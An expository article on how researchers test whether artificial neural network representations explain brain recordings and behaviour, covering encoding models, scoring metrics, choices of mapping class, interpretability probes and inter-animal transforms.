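# Testing whether a model's internal representations explain brain and behavioural data

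## What is being tested, and why a fitted mapping is needed

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Training on a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, sets the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. When the network is given an image, each unit takes on a value called its activation. In the early 2010s, neuroscientists found that the activations in some of these networks rise and fall across a set of images much as the responses of cells in the visual cortex do. This comparison has since become a routine test, in which researchers show the same stimuli to a trained network and to people or animals, then measure how much of the recorded brain activity the network's activations account for. Researchers now run the test with images, sounds, sentences and stories, and sometimes use behaviour, such as reading times, in place of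 brain recordings.

Researchers almost always compare a network with the brain indirectly. They fit a second model on part of the brain data to predict brain responses from the network's activations. The score therefore depends on both the network and the fitted model, which is much of why such scores are hard to interpret.

### One experiment from start to finish

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) studied two macaques, focusing mainly on the inferior temporal cortex (IT). IT is the highest area of the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas that primates rely on to recognise objects.

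The monkeys held their gaze still while 5,760 images appeared, each for 100 milliseconds. Every image showed a rendered three-dimensional object (an animal, boat, car, chair, face, fruit, plane or table) on a cluttered natural scene. The experimenters varied the object's position, size and pose heavily and chose backgrounds at random, so that the background did not help identify the object. Implanted electrodes recorded activity at 168 sites in IT. For each site and image, the experimenters averaged the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image came on, which gave a table with one row per image and one column per site.

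The model was a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. An automated search had picked it for its accuracy at recognising objects in a separate set of images, with different objects and backgrounds. The team ran the images the monkeys had seen through the network and recorded the activations of its 1,250 top-layer units. These activations are the model features, and they form a second table with the same rows as the first.

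For each IT site in turn, the team then took some of the images and ran a linear regression:

$$y = Xw + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ lists the site's responses to those images, $X$ holds the model features for the same images, $w$ holds one weight per feature, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the responses that the weighted features don't explain. The fitted weights define a "synthetic neuron", a weighted sum of network units that approximates this one site's responses. The team then froze the weights, computed the synthetic neuron's responses to images not used in the regression, and compared them with the responses the electrode recorded.

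The final score was the median across recording sites of the $r^2$ between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for each site's trial-to-trial variability. The network's top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance, about twice as much as the best earlier models. Explainable variance is the part of the response variance that repeats when the same image is shown again. Estimating this part, called the noise ceiling, is a separate problem.

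Those earlier models included a bank of edge filters imitating V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and HMAX, an older network with a similar hierarchy. The most informative comparison was with a hypothetical observer given only the category labels of every image. It predicted IT above chance, since IT cells partly sort images by category, but did significantly worse than the network. So knowing the categories is not enough to predict IT as well as the network does.

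### What the recordings measure

A recording unit is one measured channel of brain activity, and what it measures depends on the recording method. An electrode inside the cortex records spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to one another, though a single site may mix the spikes of several neighbouring cells. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain, each of which sums the activity of a large population of neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen level (the BOLD signal) rather than electrical activity, and does so in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which contains a great many neurons.

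The blood response also lags by seconds, and the lag differs between voxels. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a tutorial on fitting fMRI data, handles this by copying every feature at several delays, for instance 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, and letting the regression weight each copy separately. The predicted signal at second 30 then depends on what the person saw between seconds 22 and 30. With these five delays, the regression has five times as many weights to fit.

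### Correlation, R² and held-out data

Papers score predictions with one of two numbers, and readers easily confuse them. With $y_i$ for the recorded response to stimulus $i$, $\hat y_i$ for the predicted one, $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$ for the prediction error and bars for means, they are

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2\,\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2}}, \qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

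The Pearson correlation $r$ measures only how closely predictions rise and fall with the data, whatever their scale. The coefficient of determination $R^2$ compares the size of the prediction errors with those of a model that always predicts the mean. If the predictions have exactly the right pattern but vary three times too widely around the mean, $r$ is 1 and $R^2$ is −3.

$R^2$ can be negative on test data, which means that the model did worse than guessing the mean, as Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017) explain in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*. *Neuronal synchrony and the relation between the blood-oxygen-level dependent response* shows that predictions unrelated to the data but equally variable give an $R^2$ of about −1. So on new data, squaring $r$ does not give $R^2$. It also helps to check which scale a paper uses, because a noise-corrected correlation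 of 0.70 sounds better than a squared one of 49% but describes the same fit.

Both numbers must be computed on held-out data, meaning stimuli and responses not used in the fitting. A regression with 1,250 weights can reproduce the responses to 1,250 images almost perfectly, even if the features are noise. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which splits the stimuli into, say, ten parts, fits on nine, predicts the tenth, and rotates until every part has served as the test. Most current fits also penalise large weights (ridge regression), and the researcher must choose the strength of the penalty. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, choose it by splitting the training data again, so that the test data do not influence the choice.

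What a successful test shows depends on how much the held-out data differ from the data used for fitting. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the example of using recorded brain activity to distinguish cats from dogs. If the test uses new recordings of responses to the same photographs, decoding will succeed even with signals from the retina, because any two photographs produce different signals there. Only a test with different cats and dogs tests whether the area separates the categories. Yamins and colleagues refitted their regressions on half of the objects, and again on half of the categories, and found that the predicted population still reproduced how IT arranges the held-out images.

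The cat-and-dog test is a decoding model, which predicts a property of the stimulus from brain activity. The regression from network to IT site is an encoding model, which predicts brain responses from features. Yamins and colleagues also used decoding. They trained classifiers to name the object category from the 168 IT sites, and these matched human accuracy even at the most extreme poses and positions. Decoding is a good way to show that an area contains information, but for a sensory area it runs in the opposite direction to the brain's processing. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that it reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation". Tests of networks mostly use encoding models because these have to predict the whole response of every recording unit.

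### Two models, and why the second is hard to avoid

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, distinguish a model of brain function from a mapping model. A model of brain function is meant to mimic what the brain computes, and it is not trained on brain data. A mapping model links the first model's features to the recordings, and its free parameters are fitted to brain data. In the macaque experiment, the convolutional network is the model of brain function and the 168 regressions are the mapping model. With up to 1,250 weights per site, the mapping model may have as many as 210,000 fitted parameters.

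Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes "brain-tuning", in which researchers adjust a pretrained language model so that its internal representations align with brain recordings. A high score from such a model is not evidence that training on language alone produces brain-like features.

A mapping would be unnecessary if we had a complete theory that gave the exact firing rate of a given neuron for a given image. Ivanova and colleagues give three reasons why this is almost never feasible.

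Theories and measurements differ in their level of detail. For example, a theory may predict that a neuron fires more for faces without specifying how much more. A network's activations also have no physical units, so a mapping has to convert them into spikes or BOLD signal.

Researchers can know from anatomy that an electrode is in IT, but not whether the cells at its tip prefer faces or chairs. Yamins and colleagues plot three sites, of which one responds mainly to chairs, one mainly to faces and one to a wide mixture. Nobody knows in advance which units of the network correspond to these sites, so the regression has to find the correspondence from the data.

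The data are noisy and often indirect. In the macaque recordings later used in Brain-Score, each image was shown about 50 times, so averaging removes much of the noise. Language experiments often present a sentence only once, which leaves no repeats to average. When the signal is blood oxygen, the link between neural activity and the measurement is also partly unknown, so free parameters have to account for it.

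These reasons justify some fitting, but they give weaker support for as much as the field usually does. A scale and an offset would handle the difference in measurement units, and a one-to-one matching would pair network units with recording sites. Linear regression goes well beyond both, since it can model each site as any weighted sum of all the network's units. Researchers disagree about how much freedom to allow the mapping, and the choice affects which networks look like the brain.

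### From receptive fields to language models

This method is older than the networks it is now used to test. Ivanova and colleagues trace it to sensory neuroscience and to a 1981 paper on the spectro-temporal receptive field, which describes which sound frequencies, at which delays, drive an auditory neuron. Researchers applied a fixed nonlinear transformation to the stimulus, then fitted a linear model to predict the response from the transformed stimulus. These linearised models did well in V1, where edge filters describe the cells' preferences, but nobody could write down the right transformation for IT.

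Yamins and colleagues instead got their model of inferior temporal cortex (IT) from task training. They scored thousands of small networks, some with randomly drawn designs, some selected for recognising objects and some selected for predicting IT directly. Networks that were better at recognition tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among the random designs and 0.78 among those selected for recognition. The best networks selected for recognition predicted IT as well as those selected to predict it. After that, networks built by engineering labs became candidate models of the visual cortex.

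*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned the test into a public platform of the same name. Its first version averaged three scores: how well a model predicted activity in V4 (an area that feeds IT), how well it predicted activity in IT, and how closely its object-recognition errors matched people's, image by image. Networks that did better on ImageNet, a standard photograph benchmark, tended to have higher Brain-Scores, but the link was weaker among those that got at least 70% right.

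Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to language in *The neural architecture of language*, testing 43 language models against two fMRI datasets and one ECoG dataset. GPT2-xl reached close to 100% of the noise ceiling on two datasets and 32% on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to score higher (r = 0.44). The paper concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language, but a re-analysis by Hadidi and colleagues has since found that the results depend heavily on how the data were split and on simple confounds.

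The procedure has barely changed. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) scores its networks on macaque spiking data and human fMRI, using features from every other layer, ridge regression, ten-fold cross-validation and noise-corrected correlations. Teaching software from a Stanford course runs such a comparison with a single command and offers 21 metrics. This makes scores easy to produce but doesn't settle what they mean.

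### Three claims a score may have to carry

The modest claim, called the prediction claim here, is that the features predict the data. According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, if the prediction succeeds in a part of the brain, then some of the information in the features, though not necessarily all of it, is also present there. The observer with the category labels passed this test in IT, but it is not a model of vision, since it does not take an image as input. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that one model's success constrains theory only weakly, and that progress comes from testing many models against each other.

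A stronger claim, the equivalence claim, is that the network and the brain area carry the same information up to an allowed transformation, such as any linear re-weighting. A high encoding score does not establish this, because the regression runs from network to brain and can give near-zero weight to network features that don't help the prediction. A network that carried everything in IT and a great deal that IT lacks could therefore score as well as a perfect match. A score of 48.5% also leaves about half of the repeatable response unexplained. Yamins and colleagues reply that the predicted population arranges the images almost as the real one does, so much of the missing variance may be irrelevant to recognising objects. They may be right, but a similar arrangement of images is a looser standard of sameness than predicting the response at each site.

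People usually care about the mechanism claim, which is that the two systems compute their results in the same way. The best evidence for it in the macaque work is the order of the layers. The network's second-to-last layer best predicted V4, explaining 51.7% of the explainable variance, and its top layer best matched IT, though nobody had trained the network to match the brain's stages. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) reports the same ordering in another network trained on objects. But this agreement is coarse, and many different computations build from simple features to complex ones. Brain-Score's ranking assumes that the networks most functionally similar to the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's, so its scores cannot test that assumption.

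Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, required separate evidence for each of the stronger claims about language models. Besides beating severe controls at prediction, a model had to reproduce the pattern of agreement between brains, lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed a candidate mechanism from its features, and come near the reliability of the brain data. None of the 146 final comparisons passed, but two other results make this weaker evidence against the models. Only 35 of 414 predictive comparisons had a positive raw correlation, so most of the failure came at the prediction stage, before the stronger claims were at issue. On one of the three main datasets, brain activity from one person also failed the test of pattern agreement when Jia put it in the model's place. Jia is right to insist that a high score at one stage cannot make up for failure at another.

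*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) raises a more direct difficulty for the mechanism claim. It describes a way to change a network's weights while holding its input-output function almost fixed, and these changes can raise or lower neural predictivity. On the IT recordings in Brain-Score, they moved a single network's score by as much as switching to a different architecture would, but left its scores for V1, V2 and V4 essentially unchanged. The weights came from a deliberate search, and ordinary training runs may not differ as much. Still, a gap between two architectures on the leaderboard may reflect the particular weights each ended up with rather than the architectures themselves.

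## Choosing which mappings to allow

Linear regression, which Yamins and colleagues used, is more flexible than one-to-one matching but far less flexible than a mapping such as a second neural network trained to make the predictions. The set of mappings a researcher allows is called the transform class. It determines which differences between a network and a brain can lower the network's score, so the researcher has to choose it before fitting anything.

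A toy case shows how much depends on the choice of mapping. Each stimulus has two independent properties, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A network has two units, one with activation $x_1$ and the other with activation $x_2$. A neuron responds to the product, $y = x_1x_2$, so its response is high when the two properties agree and low when they differ.

In a linear regression from the two units to the neuron, the best weight on $x_1$ is the average of $x_1 y$ over the stimuli. Since $x_1^2 = 1$, this is the average of $x_2$, which is zero. The weight on $x_2$ is zero for the same reason. The best linear mapping therefore predicts 0 for every stimulus and explains none of the variance. A quadratic mapping can also use the term $x_1x_2$, and with a weight of 1 on that term it explains all of the variance.

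The quadratic mapping, not the network, computes the product, so the network's score under that mapping reflects a computation it doesn't perform. A different network with its own product unit would score 100% under either mapping. Only the linear mapping therefore distinguishes a network that computes the product, as the neuron does, from one that just passes on the inputs.

### From strict to flexible

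*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines two representations as equivalent under a class of transformations if some member of the class turns one into the other. A comparison that ignores those transformations does not distinguish them, so a match under a strict class is a stronger result than one under a flexible class.

**One-to-one matching** is the strictest class in common use. Let $X$ be the table of brain responses and $Y$ the table of network activations for the same stimuli, with the same number of columns. The distance between them is

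$$d(X,Y)=\min_{P}\lVert X-YP\rVert$$

where $P$ ranges over all ways of reordering the columns. Two representations are the same if they contain the same response profiles in a different order. In the toy case, a pair of neurons that carry $x_2$ and $x_1$ would match the network perfectly. The method needs equal numbers of neurons and units, which real recordings almost never provide.

**Soft matching** removes that restriction. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, let each neuron spread its match over several units:

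$$s(X,Y)=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and unit $j$, and the weights $P_{ij}$ cannot be negative. The weights of each neuron must add up to $1/N_x$ and those of each unit to $1/N_y$, where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of neurons and units. When $N_x = N_y$, $s$ is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. Every unit must take part because, if each neuron were matched only to its most similar unit, a network with enough units would match any set of neurons. Khosla and Williams give an example of two three-unit networks that are uncorrelated with each other but both match a six-unit network perfectly under that looser rule. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 50% against the six-unit network.

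**Rotation** allows any turn or reflection of the whole activation space. It preserves the distances and angles between stimuli, so two representations are the same if they arrange the stimuli in the same way, even if their individual units respond differently. Suppose two neurons respond as $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_2-x_1)/\sqrt2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations of two network units. A 45-degree rotation of the units reproduces both neurons exactly. One-to-one matching pairs each neuron with a unit that correlates with it at 0.71, and so explains half of the variance.

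Whether to allow rotations depends on whether individual units matter. Khosla and Williams tested this on image-recognition networks trained from different random starting weights. They rotated one network's activations in small steps and recomputed its soft-matching score with another network each time. The score fell steadily, whereas rotation would have made no difference if the units were an arbitrary choice of axes. It also fell when the two networks had different architectures or had learned from different image sets. This is probably because the activation function, the nonlinear step after each weighted sum, acts on one unit at a time and so makes the unit axes special.

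Linear maps can stretch and squash as well as rotate. Suppose a network's units respond as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the neurons as $10x_1$ and $x_2$. For the neurons, stimuli that differ in $x_1$ lie ten times further apart than stimuli that differ by the same amount in $x_2$. A linear map of the network's units can reproduce this, but a rotation can't. Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute about whether such differences matter. Some argue that they don't, because a network's next layer could undo any invertible linear transformation without changing the network's behaviour. Others reply that training is sensitive to these transformations, and that ignoring them makes all full-rank representations equivalent when units outnumber stimuli. Testing the fitted map on held-out data reveals that such matches are meaningless.

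**A linear map with a fixed output nonlinearity** passes the weighted sum through a function chosen in advance, $\hat y = g(Xw)$, and fits only the weights $w$. Firing rates cannot go below zero, so $g$ is often an exponential or a similar curve. If a neuron responds as $e^{x_1+x_2}$, the best linear map explains 78% of the variance, while a linear map followed by an exponential explains all of it. But no increasing function $g$ can reproduce the product neuron, so this class is still far less flexible than a general nonlinear mapping.

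**Multilayer networks** are among the most flexible mappings. In *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping*, Anand, Sen and Roy (2021) train one to predict brain responses from a model's activations. With enough units and data, such a network can learn nearly any function of its inputs. Two representations then count as the same if they carry the same information in any form. By that standard, an image's raw pixels predict IT as well as any model's activations could, because the brain's response starts from the same light.

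### Matching the class to the research goal

Most studies use linear regression by default. Ivanova and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the class of mappings based on what they want to find out, and they discuss eight goals.

| Goal | Mapping it permits |
|---|---|
| Find out whether brain data contain information about certain features | Any mapping that predicts held-out data above chance |
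| Find which of several feature sets best reflects a brain area | A limited one, often linear |
| Simulate experiments on a computer | Any, provided it predicts almost all of the repeatable response |
| Read off what each feature contributes | Linear, with features that have names, and preferably few non-zero weights |
| Test whether two representational spaces correspond | Whatever the hypothesis specifies, usually linear |
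| Show that a describable set of features is reflected in the signal | Any |
| Imitate how a later brain area reads out the signal | Probably sparse and partly nonlinear |
| Allow for the physics of the measurement | A specific nonlinear function, such as the shape of the blood response |

Researchers usually test neural networks to compare feature sets or to find out whether two spaces correspond, and both goals justify limiting the mapping. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of testing whether an early or a late layer of a convolutional network better predicts IT. A powerful mapping could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's and erase the difference. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to simulate experiments, since any features will do if the predictions are accurate. A high score from a large nonlinear mapping is therefore useful for simulation, but it is almost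 no evidence that the network resembles the brain.

Ivanova and colleagues also suggest measuring a mapping's complexity directly, and discuss several ways to do it. They think "linear or nonlinear" is the wrong question because it is a proxy for complexity. A linear map with weights on 500 features can be harder to interpret than a nonlinear one with two parameters.

Counting free parameters is easy, but it gives the same count for a linear and a nonlinear mapping of equal size, and for a mapping that uses three features and one that uses all of them. Minimum description length measures the length of the message needed to specify the fitted mapping in an agreed code. Sparse mappings have shorter descriptions, but the choice of code amounts to a prior belief about which mappings are likely. Sample complexity is the amount of training data a mapping needs to reach a given accuracy. A researcher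 can estimate it for any architecture by plotting accuracy against training set size, though few studies report such curves. Sample complexity does not necessarily show how much the mapping class could express.

Under the proposal, if two feature sets predict a brain area equally well, the one with the simpler mapping is the better match. In the toy case, both networks reach 100% if the quadratic mapping is available, but the network with the product unit needs only a single weight on one of its own units. The proposal does not specify how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, so when one feature set predicts slightly better but needs a considerably more complex mapping, choosing between them still requires judgement.

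### Does a linear map imitate a downstream neuron?

One theoretical argument for linear maps is biological. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so any information a linear map can extract from a brain area is available to the next area without much further computation.

The argument concerns reading information out of the brain, so it supports linear decoding models. It does not apply to the encoding models used in most tests of networks, because no neuron in the monkey receives input from the network. Ivanova and colleagues raise two further problems, even for decoding. When the data come from electrodes or sensors over the whole head, no single brain area receives all the signals that the regression combines. Real readout is also probably sparse and nonlinear, while a typical regression spreads small weights over every recorded channel.

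A linear map can also exploit signals that no neuron could use. In fMRI of V1, a line's orientation slightly shifts the voxel responses in a pattern tied to how the area lays out the visual field. A regression can decode orientation from this pattern, even though the pattern is distinct from the fine columns of cells that process orientation. So linear maps leave out some computations that neurons perform and include others that neurons don't. Limiting the number of non-zero weights would help with single-neuron recordings, but a voxel already mixes the signals of many neurons. This leaves simplicity as the main part of the biological argument for linear maps.

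### The same problem in AI interpretability

Researchers who study language models also face this difficulty when they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. High accuracy could mean that the activations encode parts of speech, or that the probe has learned the task on its own.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control task to check how well a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

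On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra layer improved part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points but allowed much more memorising. Shrinking that layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Measuring selectivity also changed a conclusion about ELMo. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because word identity is easier to read there.

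*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task allows it only one label. As a result, the task is little like language, and the best possible model for it only memorises labels. Researchers still use the idea in altered forms. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could use position as a shortcut.

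The control works because the same words recur in the test sentences, so memorising them improves the score. Memorising does not help a mapping tested on images that differ from the training images in every relevant way, but such a mapping can still compute something the network does not, as the quadratic mapping did.

Later work moved from predicting properties to intervening on the network, and the same problem arose. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable, then looks for the part of the network's activations that plays that variable's role. The researcher tests this by replacing that part with its value from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To translate between activations and variables, the researcher fits an invertible function, called the alignment map, to data.

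Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, no layer loses information about the input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps. In the experiments, the task was to work out from a short story which of two people receives an object. Flexible maps reached a 100% match even on language models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

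The flexible maps failed one test, with accuracy dropping to a low level when the names in the test stories differed from those in the training stories. Held-out data can therefore reveal some of the problem, provided the held-out items are different enough. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and they note that the older debate over probes did not settle this either.

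Limiting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, stores a "carry the one" variable when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the value from a sum that has no carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a place where this worked, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions. But the map had combined two perpendicular directions, one that only separated sums with a carry from sums without, and one that shifted the answer by ten. Deleting both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not use them, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

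### Letting brains choose the class

If no mathematical property identifies the right class of mappings, comparing brains might. Two monkeys use the same brain area to recognise objects, but their neurons do not match one to one. A model should also be allowed whatever mapping is needed to predict responses in one monkey's area from those in the other's.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) turns this into a method. It defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest of the sets of functions that map responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. One class is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it, as permutations are of linear maps. The best accuracy may fall short of 100% because individuals differ. In humans, the estimated number of neurons in the neocortex varies by up to a factor of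 two, which is one reason to doubt that one-to-one matching will work.

The method then uses the same class of mappings to compare a model with a brain in both directions. Any animal in the population should predict any other, so a model that could pass for a member must predict the brain and be predictable from it. Testing both directions addresses a weakness of ordinary encoding scores, which ignore anything in the network that the brain lacks. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) also uses the variation between individuals, but to set the score a model must reach rather than to choose the mapping.

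Searching every possible class is not feasible, so Thobani and colleagues compare a handful of known ones by two criteria. A good class should predict the same area accurately across subjects, and it should keep different areas apart. They call the combination specificity and measure it with a silhouette score:

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\big(a(i),\,b(i)\big)}$$

For the responses $i$ of one subject's area, $a(i)$ is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects, and $b(i)$ is the average dissimilarity to all other areas. A silhouette score near 1 means that areas form tight, well-separated groups. The usual silhouette score computes $b(i)$ from only the nearest other group. Averaging over all other groups is more lenient, because a mapping that fails to separate neighbouring areas can still score well if it separates distant ones. The team also checked whether dissimilarity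 grows with the distance between areas in the known processing order.

#### The simulated population

Thobani and colleagues began with artificial networks, where they could record every unit. Their "subjects" were copies of a network that models mouse visual cortex, each trained from different random weights and with the images in a different order. They replaced the network's activation function with the softplus, $g(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth curve that is always positive, and added noise like that of real spikes. They then mapped each layer's responses from one subject to another, fitting the mapping on 80% of 10,000 images and testing it on the other 20%.

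Linear regression did only moderately well in the middle layers because of the activation function, although the result seemed to suggest that the networks had learned different things. At every layer, the function's inputs were almost linearly related between subjects. Its outputs were less so, but the linear relation returned at the input to the next layer. Thobani and colleagues call this the zippering effect, because the subjects' responses part and rejoin at each layer. In a real neuron, the function's input corresponds roughly to the summed synaptic input and its output to the firing rate, which is mostly what electrodes record.

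The zippering transform follows from this. It inverts the activation function to recover one subject's input signals, applies a fitted linear map, and applies the activation function again to predict the other subject's outputs:

$$\hat y = g\big(W\,g^{-1}(x)\big),\qquad g^{-1}(x)=\ln(e^{x}-1)$$

This transform predicted the other subject substantially better than linear regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do much better, which suggests that the transform was already close to the best achievable accuracy. For real neurons, whose activation function is unknown, the team used an approximate version that rescales the inputs to look normally distributed and applies an exponential at the output.

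Zippering also had the highest specificity, ahead of linear regression, soft matching and representational similarity analysis (RSA). Soft matching did badly, giving layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4. These results contradict a common intuition that strict methods are better at telling mechanisms apart.

A stricter mapping need not be more specific, because the silhouette score depends on dissimilarity both within and between areas. With invented values, a very strict mapping might give a dissimilarity of 0.8 within an area and 0.9 between areas, for a score of only 0.11, because even responses from the same area look different under it. A well-chosen mapping might give 0.3 and 0.8, for a score of 0.63. A very flexible one might give 0.25 and 0.5, for a score of 0.5, because it can turn one area's responses into another's. In the simulation, the most flexible mappings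 lost much less specificity than the strictest ones. The seven-layer network made the layers harder to tell apart and was less specific than zippering, but it was still slightly more specific than linear regression.

#### Mice and humans

The mouse data came from 31 animals that watched 118 stimuli, 50 times each, while probes recorded from six visual areas. Predicting each held-out mouse from the others pooled together ranked the three mappings in the same order as the simulation did. Soft matching was the least accurate, followed by linear regression, and approximate zippering was the most accurate. Soft matching also had lower specificity than the other two.

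The human data were fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven visual areas. Ridge regression predicted these best, and zippering brought no noticeable improvement, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons for the activation function's effect to be visible. Ridge regression also scored highest on specificity, and it tracked the order of the visual areas better than soft matching did. Regressions limited to a few non-zero weights did worse on both accuracy and specificity. The 1,000 images were too few to fit a multilayer network, so the human results do not cover the most flexible mappings.

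Mapping in both directions changed how models compared. On the same fMRI dataset, Khosla and Williams had found that linear regression gave convolutional networks and transformers similar scores, while soft matching gave convolutional networks higher scores in the ventral stream. They took this as a reason to prefer soft matching, the stricter measure. Thobani and colleagues found that ridge regression in both directions separated the models more than soft matching did, mostly because of the brain-to-model direction. Two-way regression also gave clearly higher scores to networks trained to place units with similar responses near each other, as the cortex does, than to ordinary networks. One-way regression had failed to distinguish the two. In mice, however, all the methods separated models about equally once the two directions were averaged.

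#### Objections

A method that spreads models further apart may still rank them incorrectly, and the brain-to-model direction has its own bias. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found that networks predict macaque IT much better than IT predicts networks, whereas predictions between monkeys are symmetric. They interpret this as a real mismatch. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, then added a training penalty that concentrated a vision network's activity into fewer dimensions. The share of the network's variance that IT could predict rose from 12% to 29%, although the training used no brain data, and the network became worse at predicting IT. The gain was largest when the network's variance fell off more steeply across dimensions than it does in visual cortex. At least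 part of the brain-to-model score therefore seems to depend on how simple a network is to predict. Thobani and colleagues themselves warn that recording only a sample of an area's neurons may distort results in this direction.

The measure of specificity also depends on an agreed division of the brain into areas. Mappings score higher for reproducing that division, so the correct mapping is marked down if the boundaries are wrong or if two areas represent stimuli alike. This is a minor concern for V1 but a larger one for regions with disputed borders, and even the number of identifiable areas varies between people. Thobani and colleagues reply that the definition itself doesn't refer to areas. With a large enough dataset, an optimiser could be used to search directly for the strictest accurate mappings, and the groups of neurons that match across subjects could then reveal the boundaries.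 Nobody has yet done this.

The experiments also could not fully establish what the definition requires. The team tested only a few classes, so "the strictest accurate class" means the strictest accurate one among those. Khosla and Williams's rotation test suggests that even the linear step in zippering is too permissive, and Thobani and colleagues propose a hybrid that would allow remixing only within limited groups of units. Differences between random seeds may not represent differences between animals well. The analysis of the real recordings doesn't correct for noise in the subject used as the predictor. That probably hurts soft matching more than regression, which can average over many channels, although soft matching also did worst in the simulation, where noise was a much smaller problem.

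The best class of mapping depends on the recording method as well as on the brain. An activation function that matters for spikes made no visible difference in fMRI. Similarly, Ivanova and colleagues cite a finding that linear maps best describe how fMRI signals in different regions relate when people are at rest. Ridge regression for fMRI responses to images therefore has more than convention to support it. For spikes, a linear map with a suitable output nonlinearity is probably the better default, and a study that uses plain regression may underrate every model it tests.

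## Fitting a linear mapping, and what its score depends on

The data are rarely enough to determine the weights of a linear map. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, used network layers that often had about a million activations per image to predict the macaque IT recordings in Brain-Score, which cover 3,200 images. With a layer that size, the regression for one recording site has about a million unknown weights and at most 3,200 responses to fit. Infinitely many sets of weights reproduce those responses exactly, but they give different predictions for new images. The fitting procedure selects one set, so every choice in the procedure can change the score.

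### Building the feature table

For each stimulus, the researcher runs the network and writes the activations of one layer into a row of the table. For each filter, a convolutional layer outputs a grid of values, one for each position in the image. Flattening keeps every value as a separate feature, while average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, which discards where in the image the filter responded. Canatar and colleagues tried both and found that pooled features generally predicted responses in visual cortex worse.

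Language data require an extra step, resampling the model's activations, because words arrive at irregular times and an fMRI scanner records at fixed intervals. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, gave the model each word of a story with at least 256 tokens of preceding text (a token is a word or part of one). They then resampled the word-by-word activations to the scanner's slower rate.

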